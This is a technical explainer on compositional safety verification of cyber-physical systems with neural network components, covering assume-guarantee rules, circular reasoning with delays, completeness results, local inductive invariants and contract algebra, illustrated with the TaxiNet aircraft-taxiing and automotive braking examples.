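# Compositional verification of safety in cyber-physical systems: assume-guarantee reasoning with neural network components

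## What a cyber-physical system is and why its parts are verified separately

A cyber-physical system joins software to a physical process so closely that neither alone determines how the whole behaves. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term similarly in its glossary entry *cyber physical systems*. Examples include drones, medical devices and adaptive cruise control. Failures in such systems can hurt people, so engineers want proof that certain failures cannot happen, in addition to good test results. Compositional verification builds that proof from separate proofs about the parts. Its main technique, assume-guarantee reasoning, proves a property of each part under a stated assumption about the others, then shows that the others satisfy the assumption. The technique was developed for software and hardware whose designers could write down what every part does. Neural networks,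 which now handle some of the perception and control in cyber-physical systems, come without such a description.

### From camera to steering and back

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aeroplane near the centre line of an airport taxiway. A forward-facing camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, TaxiNet. The network outputs the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering command. The aircraft moves, the camera photographs the taxiway from the new position, and the cycle repeats.

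Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions affect its later inputs. The loop has four components, which are parts with defined inputs and outputs: the camera, the perception network, the controller, and the aircraft's dynamics, or physical motion. In the loop, a wrong estimate moves the aircraft and so changes every image that follows, whereas on a test set it is only one wrong answer. A later correct estimate may undo the damage or may come too late.

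*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses two requirements supplied by Boeing. The cross-track error must never exceed 8 metres to either side, because beyond that the aircraft has left the taxiway. The 2020 study used a tighter limit of 1.5 metres, also from Boeing. The heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because an aircraft at a steeper angle is hard to bring back. The two requirements are connected because the heading error affects how fast the cross-track error changes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) simulates an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, whose distance p from the centre line changes in each time step Δt by 5 · Δt · sin θ, where θ is the heading error. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and holds a 35-degree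 heading error would drift sideways at about 2.9 metres per second and cross the 8-metre limit in under three seconds.

### States, traces and safety

The state of a system is the information a model needs at one moment to determine what can happen next. For the taxiing aircraft, the state is its true cross-track error and true heading error. A model may keep these as real numbers or sort them into bands. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal et al., 2023) uses three bands for each in its coarsest model. The cross-track bands are left, centre and right, with the centre band reaching 2.7 metres to each side, and the heading bands are left, straight and right. This gives nine states, plus an error state for an aircraft that has exceeded either limit. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight, turn left or turn right.

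A trace is one possible sequence of values over time. In one short trace allowed by the nine-state model, the aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight, and the network wrongly estimates that it is in the left band. The controller commands a right turn, which puts the aircraft in the right band with its nose to the right. The network's next estimate, "centre, straight", is also wrong, so the controller holds course and the aircraft rolls off the taxiway.

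That trace violates a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite traces. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, once the aircraft has left the taxiway, nothing it does later can satisfy the requirement that it never leave. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, which means that every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies the property. "The aircraft eventually reaches the centre line" is a liveness property, so no finite recording can refute it. With a deadline of, say, ten seconds, it becomes a safety property, because the failure is visible when the ten seconds are up. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection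 of a safety property and a liveness property.

Model checking automatically searches all the states a model can enter for an error state. It either returns a trace that leads to an error state or proves that the model cannot reach one. The states a system can enter from its initial states are its reachable set, so a safety property like the taxiing one holds exactly when the reachable set contains no error state.

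The nine-state model shows how much the reachable set depends on the network. If every estimate is correct, an aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight stays there, so the reachable set has one member. If the estimates can be anything, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine states, plus the error state.

When a model has real-valued states, the search cannot list them all. *Abstraction of Elementary Hybrid Systems by Variable Transformation* (2014) notes that exact reachable sets are generally intractable to compute for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. To prove safety, it is enough to find a larger set that encloses the reachable set and contains no error state.

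One way to find such a set is to look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains all the initial states and that no step of the system leaves. A system that starts in the set stays there forever, and proving this requires examining only single steps. With perfect perception, the nine safe states of the taxiing model form an inductive invariant, since from each of them the controller brings the aircraft back to "centre, straight" within three steps. In the model with real-valued states, the safe states do not form an inductive invariant. For example, an aircraft 7.9 metres out and pointing 30 degrees further outwards satisfies both requirements, but in the next tenth of a second it moves another 0.25 metres and crosses the limit. Steering cannot prevent this, because it affects the position only by changing the heading. A proof for the continuous model therefore needs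 a smaller set that leaves out states near the edge with a bad heading, and finding that set is much of the work.

### What a neural network computes

After training, a neural network of the kind used here is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and its result becomes an input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels. TaxiNet has 24 layers, takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels (216,000 numbers), and returns two numbers.

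Some neural networks act as controllers, such as those in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) studies a version built from 45 small networks. Each takes five numbers (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Because every input has a physical meaning, an engineer can specify which advisory the network should give for a range of distances and angles.

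Stating a requirement is much harder for a perception network such as TaxiNet. Its estimate should be close to the aircraft's true position, but the true position is not among the network's inputs. The images that an aircraft two metres left of the line could produce depend on the camera, the light, the weather and the paint on the taxiway. A requirement on the estimates is therefore a requirement on the camera and the network together, so Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two as one subsystem in their work on generating assumptions.

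### Why one check of the whole system fails

When components run together, a state of the combined system consists of one state from each component. Three components with 100 states each can therefore have a million combinations, and ten such components can have 10²⁰. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this growth in the taxiing model, using only the controller and the dynamics, without the camera or network. This part of the model has 99 states when the cross-track error is divided into 3 intervals, 8,919 with 31 intervals and 92,709 with 101. The number of states grows roughly with the square of the number of intervals, as expected, because the model must keep both the true position and an estimate of it. These figures all use three intervals for the heading. If the heading also had 101, there would be 10,201 possible positions and about 104 million pairs of true and estimated position.

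If each of the 216,000 inputs in TaxiNet's image takes one of 256 brightness levels, there are 256 to the power 216,000 possible images, a number with about 520,000 digits. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu make the same calculation for a car's camera with 1000 by 600 pixels, where the number has more than four million digits.

These counts overstate the difficulty in one respect, because verification tools for neural networks reason about whole ranges of inputs at once instead of trying them one at a time. But the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Even a faster solver could not handle the camera, because it would need a formula for the set of images that a given position can produce, and nobody has one.

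When a network has few, meaningful inputs, tools can analyse it together with the physics by computing the set of states the system can reach at each step of the control loop. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, find that such joint analyses usually give guarantees only up to a fixed time, and that their performance degrades quickly as the system or the time span grows. In their running example, they want to prove that a car on a straight road in a crosswind never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. Joint reachability tools would not help to prove this theorem because it has no time limit.

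Simulation avoids all these obstacles but doesn't prove that the system is safe. In the 2020 study of the taxiing system, TaxiNet ran in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Such runs can reveal a violation, but even a thousand runs without one don't rule out violations under untested conditions.

### The argument in three premises

Separate verification replaces the single check with an argument. Each component gets a contract, which consists of an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that it keeps whenever the assumption holds. The conclusion that the system is safe then rests on three premises:

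1. Each component meets its contract.
2. The contracts together imply that the system is safe.
3. The assumptions hold in operation.

The first premise needs a contract precise enough to check, and a method suited to each component. Model checking may do for the controller, and reachable sets for the motion of the aircraft. The network needs either a solver built for networks or, failing that, statistics. A contract for TaxiNet and its camera might say that in daylight on a dry taxiway the estimate is never off by more than one metre and five degrees. (The figures are invented. On Boeing's data the network's average error was about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.)

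For the second premise one needs a proof that uses only the contracts and never looks inside the components. In the taxiing case it would show that the controller keeps any aircraft within 8 metres and 35 degrees as long as the estimates are as good as the contract promises. Daggitt and colleagues write the first two premises as a single formula:

ψ(N) ∧ ∀f. ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the physical world, Φ the safety property of the whole system and ψ the requirement on the network. The left half is the claim that N meets ψ, and the right half is the claim that the system is safe with any function f that meets ψ. Because N does not appear in the right half, a team that retrains its network has to verify only the left half again.

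The contracts of connected components must also be compatible. If one component's guarantee is in metres and another's assumption is about bands, someone must show that the translation between them is sound. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats verifying such translations as a separate task from verifying the contracts. The formal rule that combines two components determines whether each may rely on the other's guarantee without circular reasoning.

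The third premise is about the world, so it can't be established by a proof about a model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) separates an abstract guarantee, which holds of a model and the data behind it, from an operational guarantee, which holds of a real machine in its real surroundings. The abstract guarantee carries over to the machine only if its assumptions hold in those surroundings. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which TaxiNet put the heading in the right band for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, so a contract established on bright images can't be relied on at dusk. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence from operation, which can come from measurements of the conditions or from a monitor, a program that checks whether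 an assumption still holds while the system runs. An assumption has to be written down before anyone can gather that evidence, but when Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, they found that those about neural components were rarely stated explicitly.

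## The assume-guarantee rule and when circular assumptions are sound

Establishing Premise 2, that the contracts together imply a safe system, requires a rule for deriving a fact about a pair of components from facts about each one. The simplest such rule takes a few lines to prove, but difficulties arise when each component relies on the other, as is normal in a control loop.

### The triple and the basic rule

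Assume-guarantee reasoning works with statements of the form ⟨A, M, P⟩, where A is an assumption, M a component and P a property. The triple is true if every system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Păsăreanu and colleagues write this as a condition on every component M′ that might run alongside M:

M ∥ M′ ⊨ A ⇒ M ∥ M′ ⊨ P

The sign ∥ means "runs in parallel with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". Trying every M′ is impossible, but for finite models it is enough to treat A as a component, run it in parallel with M, and check whether the pair satisfies P. For a component that needs no assumption, A is "true".

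The finite models here are labelled transition systems. Each has a set of states, an initial state, and transitions labelled with actions such as "estimate left", so its traces are sequences of actions. Components running in parallel perform shared actions together and all other actions one at a time. Assumptions and properties are also transition systems, and their traces are the permitted sequences. A component satisfies a property if the property permits all of its traces, ignoring actions the property does not mention.

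The basic rule for two components is:

From ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩.

If M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A, and M₂ satisfies A, then the two together satisfy P. Proving ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ discharges the assumption.

To see that the rule is sound, suppose a trace of M₁ ∥ M₂ violates P. The actions of M₁ in that trace form a trace of M₁, and the actions of M₂ form a trace of M₂. Since M₂ satisfies A, A allows those actions of M₂. So M₁ ∥ A also has a trace that violates P, which contradicts ⟨A, M₁, P⟩. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives essentially this proof for communicating programs.

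Dropping the heading from the taxiing model gives a small example in which the aircraft is in the left, centre or right band. M₁ is the controller together with the aircraft, which starts in the centre. In each cycle, M₁ outputs the true band and receives an estimate. If the estimate is "left", M₁ moves the aircraft one band to the right; if it is "right", one band to the left; and if it is "centre", the aircraft stays in its band. P requires that the aircraft never leave the taxiway. M₁ by itself violates P, because an aircraft in the left band moves left and leaves the taxiway if the estimate is "right".

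Let A be the assumption that the estimate never confuses left with right. As a transition system, A has four states: one before the true band is announced, and one for each of the three bands between the announcement and the estimate. M₁ and A together have six reachable states, one for each band before the announcement and one for each band after it. In an outer band, every estimate that A permits either holds the aircraft where it is or returns it to the centre. From the centre, no estimate can move it further than an outer band. So ⟨A, M₁, P⟩ is true.

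M₂ is the camera together with the network. Suppose that its estimate is never wrong by more than one band and that a correct estimate follows every wrong one. M₂ then has eight states, because its state also records whether the last estimate was wrong. An error of one band cannot turn left into right, so A permits every trace of M₂, and the rule yields P. A does not require a correct estimate after a wrong one, because the safety of the aircraft does not depend on it. With larger components, the saving comes from leaving out such details. Here there is no saving, since M₁ ∥ M₂ also has just six reachable states.

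A camera that never delivers an image would also satisfy A, and in this model the aircraft would remain safe while waiting forever for an estimate. Whether the components keep running is a liveness question.

The rule extends to any number of components. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, describe the components as a pipeline in which each one guarantees an intermediate property if its predecessor's property holds, and the last intermediate property implies the desired property.

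### When each component assumes the other

In the basic rule, M₁ may assume A, but M₂ must satisfy A whatever M₁ does. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) reports that this asymmetric rule has nevertheless proved quite useful for checking safety. But a perception network can seldom guarantee anything unconditionally. If it was trained only on images from the taxiway, its estimates may be reliable only while the aircraft is on the taxiway, and the aircraft stays there only while the estimates are reliable.

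It is tempting to let each component assume what the other guarantees:

From ⟨P₂, M₁, P₁⟩ and ⟨P₁, M₂, P₂⟩, conclude ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P₁ ∧ P₂⟩.

This rule is unsound. Suppose M₁ outputs a bit c, M₂ outputs a bit d, and each copies the other's output without delay, so both enforce c = d. Both triples are true, because M₁ guarantees that c is always 0 if d is always 0, and M₂ guarantees that d is always 0 if c is always 0. But c = d = 1 also satisfies the equation, so the pair may output 1 forever.

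Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, gives an even smaller counterexample. In it, both components allow every behaviour, and P₁ and P₂ are the same property P. Each premise then amounts to "P holds if P holds", which is always true, so the rule would prove any property P, including ones the components don't ensure.

### Breaking the circle with a delay

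Now give each component a delay of one step and a starting value of 0. Writing cₙ and dₙ for the outputs at step n:

c₀ = d₀ = 0, cₙ₊₁ = dₙ, dₙ₊₁ = cₙ

Both outputs are 0 at step 0. If both are 0 at step n, each component copies a 0, and both are 0 at step n + 1. By induction they are 0 forever. This proof depends on the initial values as well as the delay, because if both outputs start at 1 they stay at 1, and if only one starts at 1 they swap values forever.

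Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, use delayed copying as their introductory example and observe that the conclusion does not depend on the components being copiers. Each component's contract guarantees that it outputs 0 unless the other has already broken the assumption by outputting something else, so neither can be the first to do so.

For that argument to work, the contract must be stronger than "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee". A plain implication also permits a behaviour in which the component breaks its guarantee at step 5 and the environment breaks the assumption at step 9. Abadi and Lamport therefore require that, for every n, if the environment satisfies the assumption through step n, then the component satisfies the guarantee through step n + 1. They explain that they used the plain implication in earlier work and found the stronger form later.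 The stronger form is no harder to implement, because a component could use the extra freedom of the plain implication only by predicting that its environment was about to break the assumption.

Namjoshi and Trefler express the same idea with an operator, "q constrains p", which I write here as q ▷ p. It is true of a trace if p holds at every step before which q has always held. The circular rule becomes:

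If M₁ ⊨ q ▷ p and M₂ ⊨ p ▷ q, then p and q hold at every step of M₁ ∥ M₂.

If the conclusion were false, there would be a first step at which p or q failed. Both held at all earlier steps, so the two premises imply that both hold at this step too, which is a contradiction. The premises also require the correct starting value. No steps come before step 0, so q cannot have failed earlier, and p must hold at step 0 unconditionally.

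A delay in one of the two components is enough to make the circular argument sound in the taxiing loop. The network computes its estimate from the current image, so its guarantee at step n depends on where the aircraft is at step n. The aircraft takes time to move, so its position at step n + 1 depends on estimates up to step n. If the aircraft starts on the taxiway, the estimate at step 0 is good, so the position at step 1 is good, and so on. In continuous time there is no next step, so the argument needs a different basis. Some components have the delay built in. For example, a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state, not on its current input. Maier describes a circular rule for Moore machines that is sound provided that no two of the composed machines control the same output.

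Abadi and Lamport also work through an example in which the assumptions are less obvious. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of 233,344 and 233,577,899, stored in variables a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a more realistic version, the process that changes a copies b into a private variable before subtracting it, so it goes wrong if b changes in between. It works correctly under the assumption that b does not change while a is larger. The process that changes b satisfies this assumption if it works correctly, which in turn requires that a does not change while b is larger. Each assumption is short and omits nearly everything else that the other process does.

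### Why the repair fails for liveness

The next example keeps the two copying processes, with their delay and starting value of 0, but changes the guarantees. M₁ now guarantees that c is eventually 1 if d is eventually 1, and M₂ guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees are true, since each process outputs whatever it received one step earlier. Yet both outputs stay at 0 forever, because each process outputs 1 only after the other has.

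The induction relied on there being a first step at which something went wrong. Here there is no such step, because at any moment c might still become 1 later. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". Their theorem therefore requires the assumptions to follow from the safety parts of the guarantees. In practice, this means the assumptions must be safety properties, though the guarantees may still include liveness.

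A deadline exposes the problem when M₁ is checked against its own contract, before it is combined with M₂. Suppose each output must be 1 at some point by step 10. If d has been 0 through step 9, M₂ has not yet violated its guarantee, so M₁ must output 1 by step 10. But M₁ merely copies its input, so it outputs another 0 and fails the check.

### Where the rules came from

In 1976, before assume-guarantee contracts, Susan Owicki and David Gries published a method for proving that concurrent programs with shared variables are correct. It requires proving each program separately, then checking that no statement in one program can falsify an assertion in the other's proof. This check requires the internal details of both programs, so a change to one can mean redoing the other's proof. In the early 1980s, Cliff Jones removed the need for this check by adding two conditions to each program's specification.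 The rely condition describes the interference the program must tolerate, and the guarantee condition limits the interference it may cause.

In their 1981 paper, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy specified message-passing processes with assertions about the history of messages so far. Abadi and Lamport credit Misra and Chandy with the first composition theorem they know of that could handle circular assumptions, for safety properties.

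In a chapter published in 1985, Amir Pnueli then moved the method into temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually". He had a circular theorem for safety but, by Abadi and Lamport's account, not for liveness, because he wrote liveness contracts as plain implications. Eugene Stark, also in 1985, allowed liveness assumptions as long as they were not circular. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) follows this work through to Kenneth McMillan, who later gave a rule for circular reasoning about liveness.

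*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) states a general Composition Principle. Suppose that every component keeps its guarantee under its own assumption, that the guarantees together with the system's assumption imply all the components' assumptions, and that the guarantees imply the system's guarantee. Then the system keeps its guarantee under its assumption. Abadi and Lamport note that this reasoning is circular and not always valid, and they find conditions under which it is valid. Their 1995 paper added practical proof rules. By then they had tried their theorems mostly on toy examples. The one substantial application, by Robert Kurshan and Lamport, was a multiplier circuit built recursively from four multipliers of half the width.

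Lamport himself became a sceptic. He titled a later essay *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* and headed one of its sections "When a Decomposition Theorem is Worth the Bother".

### What completeness means and what it costs

A sound rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A complete rule can also reach every true conclusion of the right form. For the basic rule, completeness means that whenever M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, some assumption A makes both premises true.

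The basic rule is complete for a dull reason: one can choose M₂ itself as A. M₂ certainly satisfies M₂. But ⟨M₂, M₁, P⟩ is then the claim that M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P, which is the very check that the rule was meant to avoid. Abadi and Lamport call the completeness of their own theorems "of no significance", because decomposition simplifies a proof only if each component works under a simple assumption. Completeness does not say whether a simple assumption exists, or how to find one. (For finite models there are algorithms that compute an assumption.)

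The trivial choice also works only if M₂ can be expressed in the language used for assumptions. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) considers two styles of reasoning about components with random behaviour. In one, assumptions are logical formulas. In the other, they are automata, like the components themselves, and the paper names completeness as a key advantage of that style. For TaxiNet and its camera, the trivial choice is impossible in any language because nobody has a formula for the images, so only a simple assumption is available.

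Namjoshi and Trefler show that several sound circular rules in practical use are incomplete. The properties they cannot prove are typically liveness properties, though some of the rules may miss safety properties too. Namjoshi and Trefler fix this by adding an auxiliary assertion h and proving the stronger statement, as one does with an invariant that is true but not inductive. The resulting circular rule is sound and complete, and h needs to mention only the variables that the components share, but someone still has to find h. They also show how to turn a circular proof into a non-circular one and back, so circularity makes some proofs easier to write but does not make more theorems provable.

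Maier considers a different kind of completeness. Sound circular rules have a side condition, such as a delay, that excludes cases like the copying example. Ideally, this condition would hold whenever the premises and the conclusion are true. Maier proves that this is impossible if the condition is checked separately for each component.

An example with infinitely many components, numbered from 1, shows why. Component i outputs either 0 forever or exactly i zeros followed only by ones. Components i and j run in parallel on one shared signal, so they must agree on every output, and P₁ and P₂ are both the property that the signal is always 0. If i and j differ, the components can never switch to 1 at the same step, so the property holds. If i equals j, they can switch together, so it fails. The premises of the naive circular rule are true in both cases, because each reduces to the claim that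 the property holds if it holds. The side condition therefore has to detect whether the two components are the same. If it classifies each component separately, using finitely many classes, then two different components, i and k, must fall in the same class when they take the role of M₁. The side condition then cannot distinguish the pair (i, i), where the property fails, from the pair (k, i), where it holds.

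A rule designer therefore has to choose between completeness and avoiding the combined system. For automatic tools, Maier recommends incomplete rules with side conditions that are easy to check, since these tools use such rules to avoid analysing the combined system. For proofs by hand, a complete rule that sometimes requires examining both components together may be better. Auxiliary assertions, as in Namjoshi and Trefler's rule, can avoid this trade-off, but Maier notes that they make proofs harder to find.

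### An invariant for the whole from local invariants

The search for a proof is often a search for an inductive invariant, and inductive invariants for large systems are hard to find because no step of any component may leave them. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the search. For each component C with assumption A and guarantee G, they look for a local inductive invariant I that meets three conditions:

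Init ∧ A ⇒ I

I ∧ Next ∧ A ∧ A′ ⇒ I′

I ⇒ G

Init describes the initial states of C, Next describes only the possible steps of C, and a prime marks the value after a step. These conditions are the usual ones for an inductive invariant that implies G, except that the proof may use A before and after every step. If every component has a local invariant and each assumption matches another component's guarantee, the conjunction of the local invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole system.

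Their running example is a simplified protocol for committing a database transaction. Several resource managers each report when they are prepared to commit. A transaction manager then tells them to commit if all are prepared, and otherwise to abort. The safety property is that no resource manager commits while another aborts. The resource managers can guarantee this only if the transaction manager behaves correctly. The two components share actions but no variables, so Dardik and Kang state this assumption in terms of which actions have occurred so far: if any resource manager has received a commit, all have reported being prepared, and if any has received an abort, none has received a commit. The transaction manager guarantees this "bridge formula" and the resource managers assume it, as in the basic rule.

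Tests of the method on two protocols used an existing tool, Endive, to search for invariants. On the full version of the commit protocol, where messages can be lost or delayed, Endive took 34.82 seconds for the whole system. When the system was split into three components, the searches took 15.44, 30.43 and 6.13 seconds, the longest being for the component that carries the messages. Run in parallel, the three searches finish in 30.43 seconds, about an eighth less than the time for the whole system. Run one after another, they take 52 seconds, which is slower than not splitting the system.

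The other protocol keeps copies of a database consistent across servers at the company MongoDB, and the gain was larger. Endive failed to find an invariant for the whole system, so Dardik and Kang wrote one by hand, and its machine-checked proof took 1,686 steps. The proofs for the three components took 61, 123 and 188 steps, less than a quarter of that in total. A shorter proof for the whole system may well exist, since the length depends on the invariant chosen. But the difference is plausibly due to how the protocol divides into components. It elects a leader for each numbered term, and much of its correctness depends on there being at most one leader per term. One component guarantees this, and the component that handles the log of entries can assume it.

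Much of the work remained manual. Endive found the local invariant for only the smallest of the three MongoDB components, and Dardik and Kang wrote the other two. They also chose the decomposition and wrote every bridge formula by hand in both case studies. The hardest part of finding an invariant has to some extent shifted to finding a good assumption. Dardik and Kang leave open whether their rules are complete, and plan to add circular composition, which would suit a control loop better than a chain of components does.

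## Contracts: how component specifications are combined and compared

The proof rules described so far start from components that already exist. In the car and aircraft industries, the specifications come first. A manufacturer divides a system into parts, orders some from suppliers, and wants to know beforehand that the finished parts will work together. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) presents a theory of contracts for this purpose, developed within the European research project SPEEDS. Its formulas combine and compare the specifications themselves, so designers can use them before anyone has built a component.

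### Implementations, environments and saturation

A contract is a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, each a condition that a trace either satisfies or violates. A trace records the values of all the system's variables over time. A component is the set of traces it allows, and connecting components leaves only the traces that all of them allow.

An environment is valid for the contract (A, G) if all its traces satisfy A. A component M implements the contract if it satisfies G in every valid environment, which holds exactly when every trace of M satisfies G ∨ ¬A (G or not A).

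For example, suppose a sensor measures a car's distance to a stationary obstacle. Let d be the true distance in metres, m the measured distance in metres and r the rainfall in millimetres per hour. The sensor's contract assumes r ≤ 5 and guarantees |m − d| ≤ 2, both at every moment. A sensor that meets this guarantee in all weather implements the contract, and so does one that is off by 30 metres only when r > 5.

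An implementation of the contract (A, G) only has to satisfy G ∨ ¬A, so (A, G) and (A, G ∨ ¬A) have the same implementations. They also have the same environments, since both assume A. Replacing G with G ∨ ¬A is called saturation. It gives all equivalent contracts the same form, so "|m − d| ≤ 2" and "|m − d| ≤ 2, or r > 5 at some moment" become the same guarantee. It also shortens the formulas for combining contracts.

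A saturated guarantee is the plain implication that Abadi and Lamport found too weak for circular arguments. If heavy rain falls in the last second of a trace, the contract therefore allows wrong readings from the start, and a proof that uses only the contract can't rely on the earlier readings. A designer who needs those readings can drop the assumption and instead guarantee that each reading is accurate if r ≤ 5 has held up to that moment.

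### Two things that contracts resemble

Contracts began in software as pairs of a precondition and a postcondition (Westman and Nyberg, 2018). The precondition must hold when a program calls a procedure, and the postcondition must hold when the procedure returns. A brake controller never returns, so its contract must describe how it behaves while its surroundings change. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) write that the main difference from software contracts is that assumptions and guarantees can describe variables that change continuously over time.

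A contract also resembles the triple ⟨A, M, G⟩, which is true exactly when M implements (A, G). But the triple is a claim about a particular component, whereas a contract is a specification and is neither true nor false. Proof rules derive facts about components from triples, while the operations below calculate one specification from others.

### Refinement

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G), written C′ ≤ C, if every valid environment of C is also one of C′ and every implementation of C′ also implements C. As a formula:

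A ⇒ A′ and (G′ ∨ ¬A′) ⇒ (G ∨ ¬A)

Designers can use refinement to check whether one component can replace another. A sensor specified to be accurate to within 1 metre in up to 10 millimetres of rain per hour can replace the sensor above. If the new sensor were specified only for up to 3 millimetres per hour, it couldn't replace the original, because it would assume lighter rain, even though its guarantee would still be stronger.

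Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pacti* that the second condition can be replaced by G′ ∧ A ⇒ G ∧ A. The new condition is easier for a computer to check because it contains no negations, and negating a long list of requirements produces an unwieldy formula.

### Composition

Composition calculates the contract of a system from the contracts of its connected parts. For C₁ = (A₁, G₁) and C₂ = (A₂, G₂), the result is:

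Assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

Guarantee: (G₁ ∨ ¬A₁) ∧ (G₂ ∨ ¬A₂)

The guarantee is that both components meet their contracts. The first part of the assumption covers traces on which both assumptions hold, and the other two cover traces on which a component breaks its contract. Correct components never produce traces of the second kind, so admitting them is harmless and reduces what the environment must ensure. For example, the environment has to ensure A₂ only on traces where the first component meets its contract, which is how one component's guarantee discharges the other's assumption.

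For saturated contracts, the assumption of the composed contract simplifies to (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂) and the guarantee to G₁ ∧ G₂. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives this version for any finite number of contracts. Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli (2023), in *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, trace the formula to Abadi and Lamport's composition principle. The composed contract is the strongest one that meets two conditions. The two components together must implement it, and each component, combined with any valid environment of the whole, must be a valid environment for the other.

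The sensor sends its reading m to a brake controller, whose contract assumes |m − d| ≤ 3 and guarantees full braking whenever d ≤ 40. The controller receives only m, but it can implement the contract by braking fully whenever m ≤ 43, because a reading that is at most 3 metres too high can't exceed 43 when the true distance is 40 or less.

If r ≤ 5, either the sensor breaks its contract, which the second part of the assumption covers, or its error is at most 2 metres. An error of 2 metres satisfies the controller's assumption, so the first part applies. The first two parts together therefore reduce to r ≤ 5. The third part concerns only a faulty controller, and a designer can leave it out. Without the internal variable m, the system contract is:

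Assume r ≤ 5. Guarantee full braking whenever d ≤ 40.

The car can also have a contract, which assumes that the car starts more than 40 metres from the obstacle, never exceeds 20 metres per second, and brakes fully whenever d ≤ 40. If the car decelerates at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 20² / (2 · 8) = 25 metres, so the contract can guarantee d ≥ 15. Composing this contract with the previous one guarantees that the car stays at least 15 metres from the obstacle, provided that r ≤ 5 and the conditions on starting distance and speed hold. The car's motion feeds back into the sensor, but the assumptions are not circular, because the sensor's contract assumes something only about the rain. A perception network that is reliable only while the vehicle stays on its course would be harder to compose.

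*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz et al., 2025) uses a similar braking system with three distance sensors. The radar is accurate within a stated bound if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser is accurate within that bound if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a neural network, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser readings lie within the bound, so the median does too, whatever the network outputs. The remaining conditions need testing, so ScenicProver allows contracts that hold with a stated probability.

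The basic assume-guarantee rule is a special case of composition. If the contracts are (A, P) and (true, A), the formula gives the assumption A ∨ ¬A, which is always true, and the guarantee A ∧ P.

### Conjunction, merge and quotient

The table gives the other operations for saturated contracts, with composition for comparison. If a contract is not saturated, its G must first be replaced by G ∨ ¬A.

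| Operation | Assumption | Guarantee | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition C₁ ∥ C₂ | (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(G₁ ∧ G₂) | G₁ ∧ G₂ | Specify a system from its parts |
| Conjunction C₁ ∧ C₂ | A₁ ∨ A₂ | G₁ ∧ G₂ | Join requirements that apply under different conditions |
| Merge C₁ • C₂ | A₁ ∧ A₂ | (G₁ ∧ G₂) ∨ ¬(A₁ ∧ A₂) | Join requirements that must apply together |
| Quotient C₁ / C₂ | A₁ ∧ G₂ | (G₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬(A₁ ∧ G₂) | Specify a missing part |

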